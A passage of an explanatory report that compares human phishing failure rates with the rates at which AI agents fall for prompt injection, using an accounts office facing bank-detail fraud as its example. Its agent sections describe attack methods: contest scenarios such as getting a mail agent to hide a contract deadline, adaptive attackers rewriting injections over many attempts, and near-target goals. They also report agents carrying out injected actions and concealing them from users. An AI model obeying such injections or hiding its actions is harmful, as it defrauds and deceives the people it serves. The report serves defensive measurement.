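The highest rate comes from a much smaller experiment. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on 101 people in four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked. The second received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI tool researched each person online and wrote them an individual email, and 54% clicked. For the fourth, humans could improve the AI's emails, and 56% clicked.

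The groups had about 25 people each, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The researchers recruited participants around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so an email from a stranger would have seemed less odd to them than to a clerk at work. Clicking also posed no risk to their employers.

A larger experiment supports the direction of the result but not its size. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that AI personalisation multiplied link clicks by 2.4 in a field study with two partner institutions. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) states that the participants were 7,741 employees of a German technical university.

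AI authorship alone seems to matter less. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, a security vendor's account of its own simulations, reports failure rates of 2.78% for AI-written emails and 2.25% for human-written ones. In *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails and sent older people the nine that seemed most likely to work. About 11% of the recipients clicked, close to the rate for office workers in ordinary phishing simulations.

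### From a click to a loss

Many studies count only clicks, but someone who clicks may recognise the fake page and close it before doing any harm. Lain and colleagues also counted "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached document. Employees took a dangerous action on 4.14% of the emails, or 73% as often as they clicked.

That 73% is probably too high. The company could not tell when someone opened an attachment without enabling its macros, so for those emails the researchers set the number of clicks equal to the number of dangerous actions. For privacy reasons, the company also did not check whether submitted passwords were real, so some employees may have deliberately entered fake ones. Dividing the number of dangerous actions by the number of emails sent to each group gives a rate of about 7.6% for emails without a warning and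 2.4% for emails with one.

Neither figure measures payment fraud. The company in Lain's study prepared a simulated "CEO fraud", in which an attacker impersonates a senior executive, but cancelled the exercise because the emails confused staff. The emails at UC San Diego Health were designed to get people to reveal passwords or download malicious files. A request to change a supplier's bank details may contain no link, and the clerk can unwittingly complete the fraud using only the office's own software.

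For the accounts office, the rate of dangerous actions therefore stands in for the chance that the clerk believes a fraudulent request. If that chance is 7.6%, and the confirming telephone call exposes nine in ten of the frauds the clerk believes, then 0.76% of fraudulent requests succeed. With 20 fraudulent requests a year, the firm loses money about once every six and a half years. If the call exposes only half of the frauds the clerk believes, because a convinced clerk often skips it or dials the number in the email, the firm can expect a loss roughly every 16 months. The firm could not learn from a survey of click rates how many of these frauds the call exposes.

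### What happens when the emails keep coming

In the first month at UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees failed. By the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once. In Lain's study, 32% of participants clicked at least once in 15 months and 25% took at least one dangerous action. These cumulative figures are high because people had repeated chances to fail, eight of them at UC San Diego Health. The rates per email stayed far lower.

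If every email were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, the share of people who fail at least once in n emails would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the failure rate per email. For eight emails, this gives about 66% at UC San Diego Health and 37% at Lain's company. Both are somewhat above the observed figures, as one would expect if some people fail repeatedly while others rarely do. At UC San Diego Health, 26% of employees failed at least twice, and one failed every time. But repeat offenders account for only part of the problem, since 30% of the staff failed exactly once. Removing the most gullible employees would leave plenty of others for an attacker to find.

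Attackers can also send the same email to many people. If each of 20 employees has a 10% chance of clicking, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. UC San Diego Health alone receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) calculates that even a filter that worked 99.9% of the time could let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails. Those emails would draw about 1,900 clicks a month at the average failure rate in the simulations.

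The same staff can therefore have a failure rate of 13%, 56% or nearly 100%, depending on whether it is measured per email, per person over eight months or per campaign. An agent's failure rate per attempt should be compared with the per-email rate.

### Reporting and false alarms

At the financial technology firm, 9.6% of recipients reported the phishing email to the security team, almost as many as clicked. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 templates that drew both clicks and reports, and found that for nine of them the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. They think that is too little time for a security team to act unless it automates its response.

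Lain and colleagues found about the same reporting rate, 9.4% of simulated emails, with no decline over the 15 months. Employees who used computers for a wide range of work reported 22%. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery. The researchers estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 employees, the company would receive between 8 and 25 reports, very likely including one in the first five minutes. During the last five months of the study, reports from staff also identified 252 real phishing campaigns, which included nearly 29,000 emails in total.

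Click rates leave out recovery, which includes reporting the email. Among employees who took a dangerous action and saw no training page, 6% reported the email immediately afterwards. Training may improve reporting more than it reduces clicks. DomainTools, summarising Verizon's 2025 report, writes that training in how to report phishing was having a positive effect. If the accounts office replaces its clerk with an agent that silently discards hostile emails, the firm loses the warnings that reports provide, even if the agent is harder to fool. The firm could get them back by having the agent flag whatever it rejects.

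Warnings from colleagues help less against a fraud aimed at one person. If only an accounts clerk receives the request, nobody else can report it first.

People also raise false alarms. About 68% of the reports at the company Lain studied concerned malicious emails, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues point out in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) that legitimate workplace email also contains links, attachments and urgent language, which makes such mistakes easy. For the accounts office, false alarms matter as well as missed frauds. A clerk or an agent could block every fraudulent request by refusing all changes of bank details, but suppliers who really had changed banks would go unpaid.

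### The same traps for people and agents

No published study appears to have made the ideal comparison, which would send the same phishing emails to people at work and to agents that could act on them. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of about 9% to 20% with an agent failure rate above 97%, but the human figures come from other studies that used different emails, and the researchers had optimised the instructions to make the agents fail.

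Heiding and colleagues asked language models to judge phishing emails, including some that had fooled their human participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But judging an email on request is easier than noticing a phishing email while doing something else. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents that had to handle an inbox. Six agents rejected every phishing email from older public collections, but several failed badly on emails that the researchers had adapted to the agents. The study had no human group, so nobody knows whether the adapted emails would have fooled a clerk.

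*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared people and agents on the same website tasks. The websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, for example by adding an unwanted item to a shopping basket. The dark patterns succeeded against people 31% of the time and against six agents between 60% and 79% of the time. When the researchers removed them, neither people nor agents made the unwanted choices, so the dark patterns were the cause.

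The gap between people and agents depended heavily on the type of trick. Designs that relied on social proof, such as claims that many other shoppers were buying an item, worked on people 18% of the time and on agents between 60% and 94% of the time. Designs that slipped in extra costs worked on people 55% of the time and on one agent 50% of the time. *SusBench* (2025), a smaller comparison of 29 people and five agents, found that the two groups avoided dark patterns about equally well overall.

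The agents in both studies ran on models that are now more than a year old, and a shop's pushy sales tactics differ from fraud, so the absolute rates are poor estimates for an accounts office today. The differences between tricks are more informative because they suggest that no fixed multiplier will convert a human failure rate into an agent's.

### The range of a human reference rate

The measured click rates span a factor of nearly 40:

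| Email and recipients | Share who clicked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median of industry email simulations | 1.4% | Help Net Security, citing Verizon |
| False login alert, healthcare staff | 1.9% | Ho and colleagues |
| Mixed lures with a warning, large company | 3.5% | Lain and colleagues |
| Easy lures, financial technology staff | 7.0% | Rozema and Davis |
| Mixed lures without a warning, large company | 10% | Lain and colleagues |
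| Hard lures, financial technology staff | 15.0% | Rozema and Davis |
| False vacation policy, healthcare staff | 30.8% | Ho and colleagues |
| Expert or AI-written email, university recruits | 54% | Heiding and colleagues |

There is less evidence on harmful acts. In Lain's data, the rate for untailored mass emails was about 2.4% with a warning and 7.6% without. If personalisation multiplied harmful acts by 2.4, as it did clicks in the German study, the higher figure would rise to about 18%. A reasonable range for the clerk's chance of believing a fraudulent request, before the telephone call, is therefore perhaps 2% to 20%. This rough range is based on password theft rather than payment fraud, and a well-researched attack on a particular clerk could have a higher chance of success.

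Averaging these rates into one figure would not make them more useful, because the rate depends on the message. UC San Diego Health could have reported a failure rate of 2% by sending all its staff the login alert, or 30% by sending them all the vacation notice. Real attackers also choose their messages, and have good reason to keep using the ones that work. Suppose the accounts office required its agent to fail less often than an average human rate of 10%. An agent that ignored every false login alert could meet that standard while accepting most of the false bank details it received. The firm needs to know how often the clerk accepts fraudulent changes of bank details, and to test the agent on the same requests.

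## How injection failure rates are measured on agents

An agent is easier to test than a clerk because the firm can send it the same fraudulent request a thousand times overnight and wipe its memory after each one. These tests produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for Claude Opus 5 alone range from zero to 91%, depending on how the testers attacked it, what they counted and which safeguards they switched on.

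### How a test is built

A test scenario needs a user task, an injection point, an attacker's goal and a success check. For the accounts office, the user task might be to process the morning's supplier emails. The injection point is the body of one email in an otherwise ordinary mailbox. The attacker's goal is to replace one supplier's account number with the fraudster's. The success check can be a short program that looks up the account number once the agent has finished.

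*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes AgentDojo, a test suite that many researchers use. It has four simulated settings (office software, banking, travel booking and team chat) and more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Its success checks inspect the simulated world after each run, for example to see whether money has moved, so an agent that only writes that it will make a transfer does not count as having failed.

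AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to test whether the agent can carry it out. Without this control, an agent that can't update a database record would look secure against attacks that require it to.

Testers should also measure how often the agent raises false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to distinguish web pages containing injections from clean copies of the same pages. GPT-6 Astra missed fewer than 4% of the injections when reading the pages as HTML, but wrongly flagged 14% of the clean copies. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% of the clean copies, but missed about a fifth of the injections. An accounts agent with GPT-6 Astra's false alarm rate would hold up about 53 of the office's 380 genuine requests a year.

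### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts.

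The organisers built 41 scenarios and used 37 of them for the final figures. Each scenario was a conversation between a user and an agent, stopped partway through, with a blank in an email, file or web page for the contestant's text. The contestant could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to bring about. Once the text was inserted, the agent had one turn to respond, during which it could use its tools several times. In one scenario, the contestant had to get an agent sorting a user's mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it.

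Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as email or banking software, 3.1% against agents operating a screen and 2.5% against programming agents. A model's score on a hard science test poorly predicted its resistance to attacks.

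These rates depend on an unusually strict definition of success. In most scenarios, a program first checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final message left the user unaware of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the second check in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. An accounts firm would want the harmful-action rate, because a changed account number can cost money whether or not the agent mentions it, although a mention would give someone a chance to reverse the change before the payment run.

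The failure rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The 3.2% rate is lower because it also includes every attack they tried but did not submit, counted as a failure.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation they are trying to disrupt. That is reasonable with respect to what attackers know, but the contestants' skill varied widely and a few of them had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a skilled attacker's rate could be well above the average. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is also not comparable to the roughly 10% of phishing emails that office workers click on, because those emails were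 finished, while many of the contestants' attempts were experiments.

All 13 models date from 2025. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from its competitions, choosing attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic published results from it in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the tests Anthropic ran on the model. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

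The test conditions differed between models. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with general filters that route some requests to an older Claude model. Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, which may include extra protection.

### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition, but contestants found at least one successful attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. The per-scenario rate counts a scenario as failed if any attempt succeeds, so it can only rise as more attempts are made. Opus 4.5 faced an average of more than 300 attempts per scenario, and its per-scenario rate would probably have been much lower with 30.

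A third measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, often written as k. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single very strong attack in another Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Even the single-attempt rate is nine times the competition's rate for the same model, presumably because the test left out weak attacks.

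Changing the denominator from attempts to scenarios can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios against models operating a computer screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and five against Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, so Fable 5.1 was safer per attempt. But Fable 5.1's two failures occurred in two different scenarios and all five of Opus 5's in one, so Opus 5 was safer per scenario. There were too few successes for either ranking to be reliable.

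Published figures do not always make the unit clear. Hofer and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 5% for GPT-5, and a 30% rate of at least one success in four independent attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four would be at most 20%, so the two figures must be based on different counts.

The agent's rate per attempt is the one to compare with the clerk's. To guard against one persistent fraudster, the accounts office needs the rate within k attempts, where k is the number of emails the fraudster can send before somebody notices. The rate per scenario is more useful to the agent's developers, who can find weak spots with it.

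### Injections found on live web pages

Most tests use injections that researchers or contestants wrote. Chen and colleagues instead collected theirs from pages that a working browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They left each injection unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a clean copy for comparison. Their collection has 38,675 pairs of pages. Of these, 32,187 contain injections from live websites, and the rest come from an older, synthetic set.

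The researchers then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks from the collection. They first gave each agent the original injection. If that failed, one language model analyzed the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection. This cycle repeated until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts. A program checked whether each run had met the attacker's goal.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change something |
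|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Success rates for the original injections (first column) are a poor guide to success rates for the adaptive attacker (second column). Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but the adaptive attacker eventually succeeded against it on 95% of tasks, compared with 31% for Sonnet 5. A firm that tested only on known injections could easily buy the agent that is more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

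The last column covers goals that require the agent to change something, such as a file or a record, rather than only give the user a false answer. These goals are the closest match to a change of bank details. Sonnet 5's failure rate was 7.9% on these goals and 40.6% on goals that affected only its answer. But false answers can also cost the accounts office money if a person pays invoices on the agent's advice.

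The rates within 64 attempts apply to an attacker who can watch the agent work and reset it after every failure. A fraudster could not do this to an agent in a real accounts office, but could buy the same product and practise on that.

The same study also shows how much the measured rate can depend on the success check. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 judged whether each agent's reply or tool use followed the injection on the page. Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.7% of pages, all of which it had correctly flagged as attacks when asked only to classify them. In the adaptive test, the original injections met the attacker's goal on 2.05% of Sonnet 5's tasks. The samples and set-ups differed, but much of the gap probably arose because the judge counted any compliance, while the program in the adaptive test counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal.

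### The attacker's choice of goal

Suppose a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. A typical test checks whether an injection can make the agent do something unrelated, such as changing the user's password. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested injections with goals much closer to the user's own, such as a payment of 51 or a payment on the wrong date, which they call near-target attacks.

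The researchers used a language model to generate wrong or harmful variations on the correct outcome, along with injections meant to cause them. They tested every agent with the same three injections per test position and did not revise the injections in response to failures. They left out positions that the agent never read and did not count errors that the agent also made without an injection. The table gives the share of AgentDojo positions where at least one of the three injections succeeded.

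| Agent's model | Unrelated goal | Harmful near-target goal | Incorrect near-target goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 4.1% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 8.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 5.7% | 32.4% |

Injection success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 differ by less than a percentage point on unrelated goals, but by 25 points on incorrect near-target goals. The rate for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist injection, was 1.6% on unrelated goals and 21.5% on incorrect near-target ones. On AgentDyn, a second suite of agent tasks, no unrelated goal succeeded against Opus 5, but incorrect near-target goals succeeded at 16.5% of positions.

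Part of this increase could come from differences in how success was checked. A near-target attack counted as successful if the agent made the specified tool call, while an attack with an unrelated goal had to change the simulated environment. But the difference also appears in tasks that only involve answering questions or processing documents, where a language model judged both kinds of attack. In those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 0.4% for unrelated goals and 33.0% for incorrect near-target ones. Human experts agreed with the judge in 91% to 93% of the cases they checked. They also found that 2% to 13% of the near-target goals they sampled, depending on the type, weren't wrong or harmful, so the true rates may be a little lower.

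Many of these failures would cost very little, and an attacker would gain little from an overpayment of 1. But a fraudulent change of bank details is a near-target attack on an accounts agent, because the agent's job includes making such changes. Phishing follows a similar pattern, in that people click more often on emails that fit their work. A firm that tests its agent with outlandish goals will probably get a reassuring failure rate that is a poor guide to its risk of invoice fraud.

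### What developers report in their system cards

Besides the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on programming, computer use and browser use, and reported each result with and without safeguards against injections. The safeguard for programming and computer use was a set of probes that inspect incoming content. The browser safeguard was auto mode, which includes the same probes.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
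|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing in Claude Cowork | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

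Gray Swan trained the automated attackers for the programming tests on the same 40 scenarios it later used in the evaluation. Anthropic calls this test permissive because a real attacker would not know the target so well. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks, a stress test rather than a realistic threat. The browser attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1.

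The programming figures are for a combination of models. A filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests diverted most requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the first programming test. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and none of those attacks succeeded. These results are good, but the filter determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, and the diverted ones may have been harder to resist. The combined rate is the one to use because customers get the whole combination.

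Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Under the stronger attacker, 19% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 when it reasoned before responding and 40% when it did not. Gray Swan discovered that the model had been reasoning in some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards. The September card corrects the error.

Such figures go out of date quickly, as those for Opus 5 show. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported, from the model's original system card, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a newer browser test in the September card, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the first card to 4.8% in the second, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The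 stronger programming attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts against Opus 5 with the model's safeguards off. Fable 5.1 also has a successor, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

Other developers have published less detail. VentureBeat compared system cards for an earlier generation of models and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks but did not break them down by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google claimed increased resistance but did not give absolute rates of that kind. Outside tests of newer models from both companies, including Gong and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, give rates and state the test conditions.

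### How many clean attempts are enough

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

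When none of n injection attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a public challenge, 6,000 emails failed to extract an assistant's secret, a result compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 2,000.

For a software company whose 500 customers each receive 20 fraudulent requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one successful fraud a year across all customers. To show that the rate is no higher, the company needs about 30,000 test attacks with no successes. If one attack succeeds, it needs about 47,000 attacks in total to support the same claim.

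Those attempts also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one attack are not. In the browser test without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have affected about 26 of the 110 scenarios. They affected only 10, so some scenarios were evidently much easier to attack than others.

Repeats still have some value, because a model's response varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so many did not. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for partly repetitive data. If each scenario has m runs, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is

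n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The clustering of Fable 5.1's 29 failures implies a correlation of at least 0.2. With ten runs per scenario, the correction divides the number of attempts by 2.8. The table applies this correction to two tests of Anthropic's models with auto mode, in which no attack succeeded against those models. This assumes that the correlation stays at 0.2 when the safeguards are on, which nobody can check without failures to analyse.

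| Test | Highest plausible rate if all runs are independent | With a correlation of 0.2 | If repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent, 72 scenarios run ten times | 0.42% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Fable 5.1 in the browser, 110 scenarios run ten times | 0.27% | 0.76% | 2.7% |

Even the most favourable of these bounds is 27 times the software company's target of 1 in 10,000. To lower the bound to the target with ten runs per scenario, the company would need about 84,000 runs of 8,400 different attacks.

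Finding that many different attacks is difficult. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but not near-copies, before calculating their rates. One contestant supplied 63 successful attacks that were nearly identical and together worked in 21 scenarios. A test set that included all 63 would mostly measure whether an agent could resist that one idea. Attacks generated in bulk by a language model could have the same problem, so the company should group similar attacks and report the number of groups along with the number of attempts.

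The rule of three also applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. A thousand replays of known injections can establish a low failure rate only against known injections. Kimi K2's failure rate against them was low until the attacker started revising them.

### How often agents meet injections

The number of successful frauds depends on how many hostile messages reach the agent and how often they work. There is much less evidence about how many reach it. Chen and colleagues provide some of the best data, because they started from pages that a deployed agent had read. A classifier and search patterns picked out 1,152,315 suspicious pages over almost 13 months. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three language models vote twice on each page and kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes.

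That is about 150 pages a day from one company's browser agent, enough to show that injections are a routine hazard on the web. These pages were 5.3% of those left after duplicates were removed, but all of those had already looked suspicious. The share among all the pages the agent visited must be far lower, and it cannot be estimated from the 5.3%. The count also leaves out injections that the first filters missed, and the researchers kept only a daily sample of the pages that matched their search patterns.

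Most of the injections appear to be crude. The originals succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks against any of the seven agents. In 24% of the pairs in the full collection, the injection and the page shared no language, usually because someone had put English text on a page in another language. This suggests that many attackers were targeting any agent that visited the page rather than a particular victim.

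A firm can't measure injections in its own traffic just by counting a detector's alarms, because most alarms can be false when injections are rare. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 contains an injection. The most accurate detector that Chen and colleagues tested, a small model trained for the purpose, wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages. It would raise about 136 alarms per 10,000 pages, about 135 of them false. Someone would have to review the flagged pages to get a usable count.

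These data come from web pages, and the rate for supplier emails could be quite different. The figure of 20 fraudulent requests a year in the accounts office example is an assumption. A real office could replace it with its own count, adding one attempt each time staff phone a supplier to confirm a change of bank details and learn that the supplier never asked for it.

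## How accurate the method is for people and whether it carries over to agents

The accounts office can measure how often its agent fails by attacking it, but the clerk's 0.0003 chance of making an unconfirmed change is a calculated estimate. Before using such a figure as an agent's limit, the firm needs to know how closely HRA estimates match people's actual error rates and whether the reasoning behind them applies to a language model.

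### Agreement between analysts

Different analysts should reach similar figures for the same task, and those figures should match how often people fail, but agreement between analysts does not guarantee accuracy. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, compare the problem to marking essays. Two examiners may give the same grade, but somebody still has to check whether it reflects what the student knows. In an NRC evaluation of expert judgement, the experts' estimates of error probabilities were consistent, but nobody had recorded actual error frequencies to compare them with.

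In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a benchmark exercise on human reliability. The fifteen teams came from eleven countries and included plant operators and licensing bodies. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes their methods. All the teams analysed the same cases, but their estimates for the same actions differed by orders of magnitude, even between teams that used the same method. The exercise could not show whose estimates were best, because it compared analysts only with each other.

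*The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques* (Kirwan et al., 1997) tested estimates against real error rates. Thirty British assessors estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks without seeing the true rates. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the nuclear reprocessing industry. Of all the estimates, 72% fell within a factor of ten of the true rate and 38% within a factor of three. For 23 of the 30 assessors, the estimates had a statistically significant positive correlation with the true rates. No method was clearly more accurate than the others.

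Counting an estimate as accurate when it falls within a factor of ten of the true rate is a lenient standard. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, any estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is close enough. For the clerk, an estimate of one unconfirmed change every eight years would pass if the true rate were anywhere from one every ten months to one every 80 years. More than a quarter of the estimates in the study were off by more than a factor of ten.

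### Predictions tested on control-room crews

The most demanding tests of HRA used working reactor crews. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports on experiments at a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews each faced two kinds of simulated accident, in an easy version and a harder one with extra faults. In one kind, a tube burst in a steam generator, where reactor heat turns water to steam. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply. Thirteen teams of analysts, using methods that included THERP, HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and ATHEANA, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who scored them had not seen the predictions.

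Some of the extra faults gave the crews false or missing information. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) lists the results, including the three pairs shown here.

| Task | Failures with good readings | Failures with false or missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | At most 1 of 14 crews | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
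| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The relief valve gives the cleanest comparison. Half the crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve open, and they all dealt with it. The other half had an indicator that showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island, and none did. In the other two pairs, the harder version also included a second equipment fault, so the bad readings may not explain the whole difference.

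The analysts expected these tasks to be hard but often underestimated how hard. For the valve with the false indicator and the steam generator with missing readings, a notable number of estimates fell below the range consistent with the crews' results. For the emergency cooling, nearly every team predicted a failure probability above 0.1, and many were still too low. The study's deadlines were stricter than those in an ordinary plant analysis, which explains some of the gap. But HRA underestimated failure when people were given false information, which is also how a fraudster works.

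The predictions also differed widely from each other, by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water, even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task. The second range may be narrower because the teams had by then seen the results of the first experiment. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. The NRC warns regulators about this because they often assume that certain methods give safely pessimistic figures.

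The experiment was a weak test of the estimates for easy tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the plausible failure probabilities span about three orders of magnitude. The data rule out only values above roughly 0.1, so estimates of 0.001 and 0.05 would both have fit.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a smaller follow-up with four crews on an American simulator and nine teams of analysts. This time at least two teams used each method, so the researchers could check whether teams using the same method got similar results. For most tasks, the highest of the nine estimates was 10 to 30 times the lowest. Every team correctly identified the easiest task, but the highest estimate for it was about 1,000 times the lowest. All four crews failed the hardest task, and only the teams using ASEP did not underestimate the chance of failure. SPAR-H gave less consistent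 results than the other methods, although two or three teams per method are too few to be conclusive.

### What HRA can defend

Swain himself doubted the accuracy of the figures. His 1990 review, *Human Reliability Analysis*, listed shortcomings in the field, including inadequate data, poor agreement between experts, too little proof of accuracy and too little psychological realism. Erik Hollnagel, the psychologist who developed CREAM, went further, arguing that analysts had borrowed the idea of a failure probability from machine parts and that human work does not divide into components in the same way. On this view, failures depend mainly on the situation, so an analyst should study how situations vary instead of looking for a fixed error rate in the person. In *Human reliability data, human error and accident models*, Le Bot, of the French utility EDF, was not sure that a foolproof theoretical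 framework was possible.

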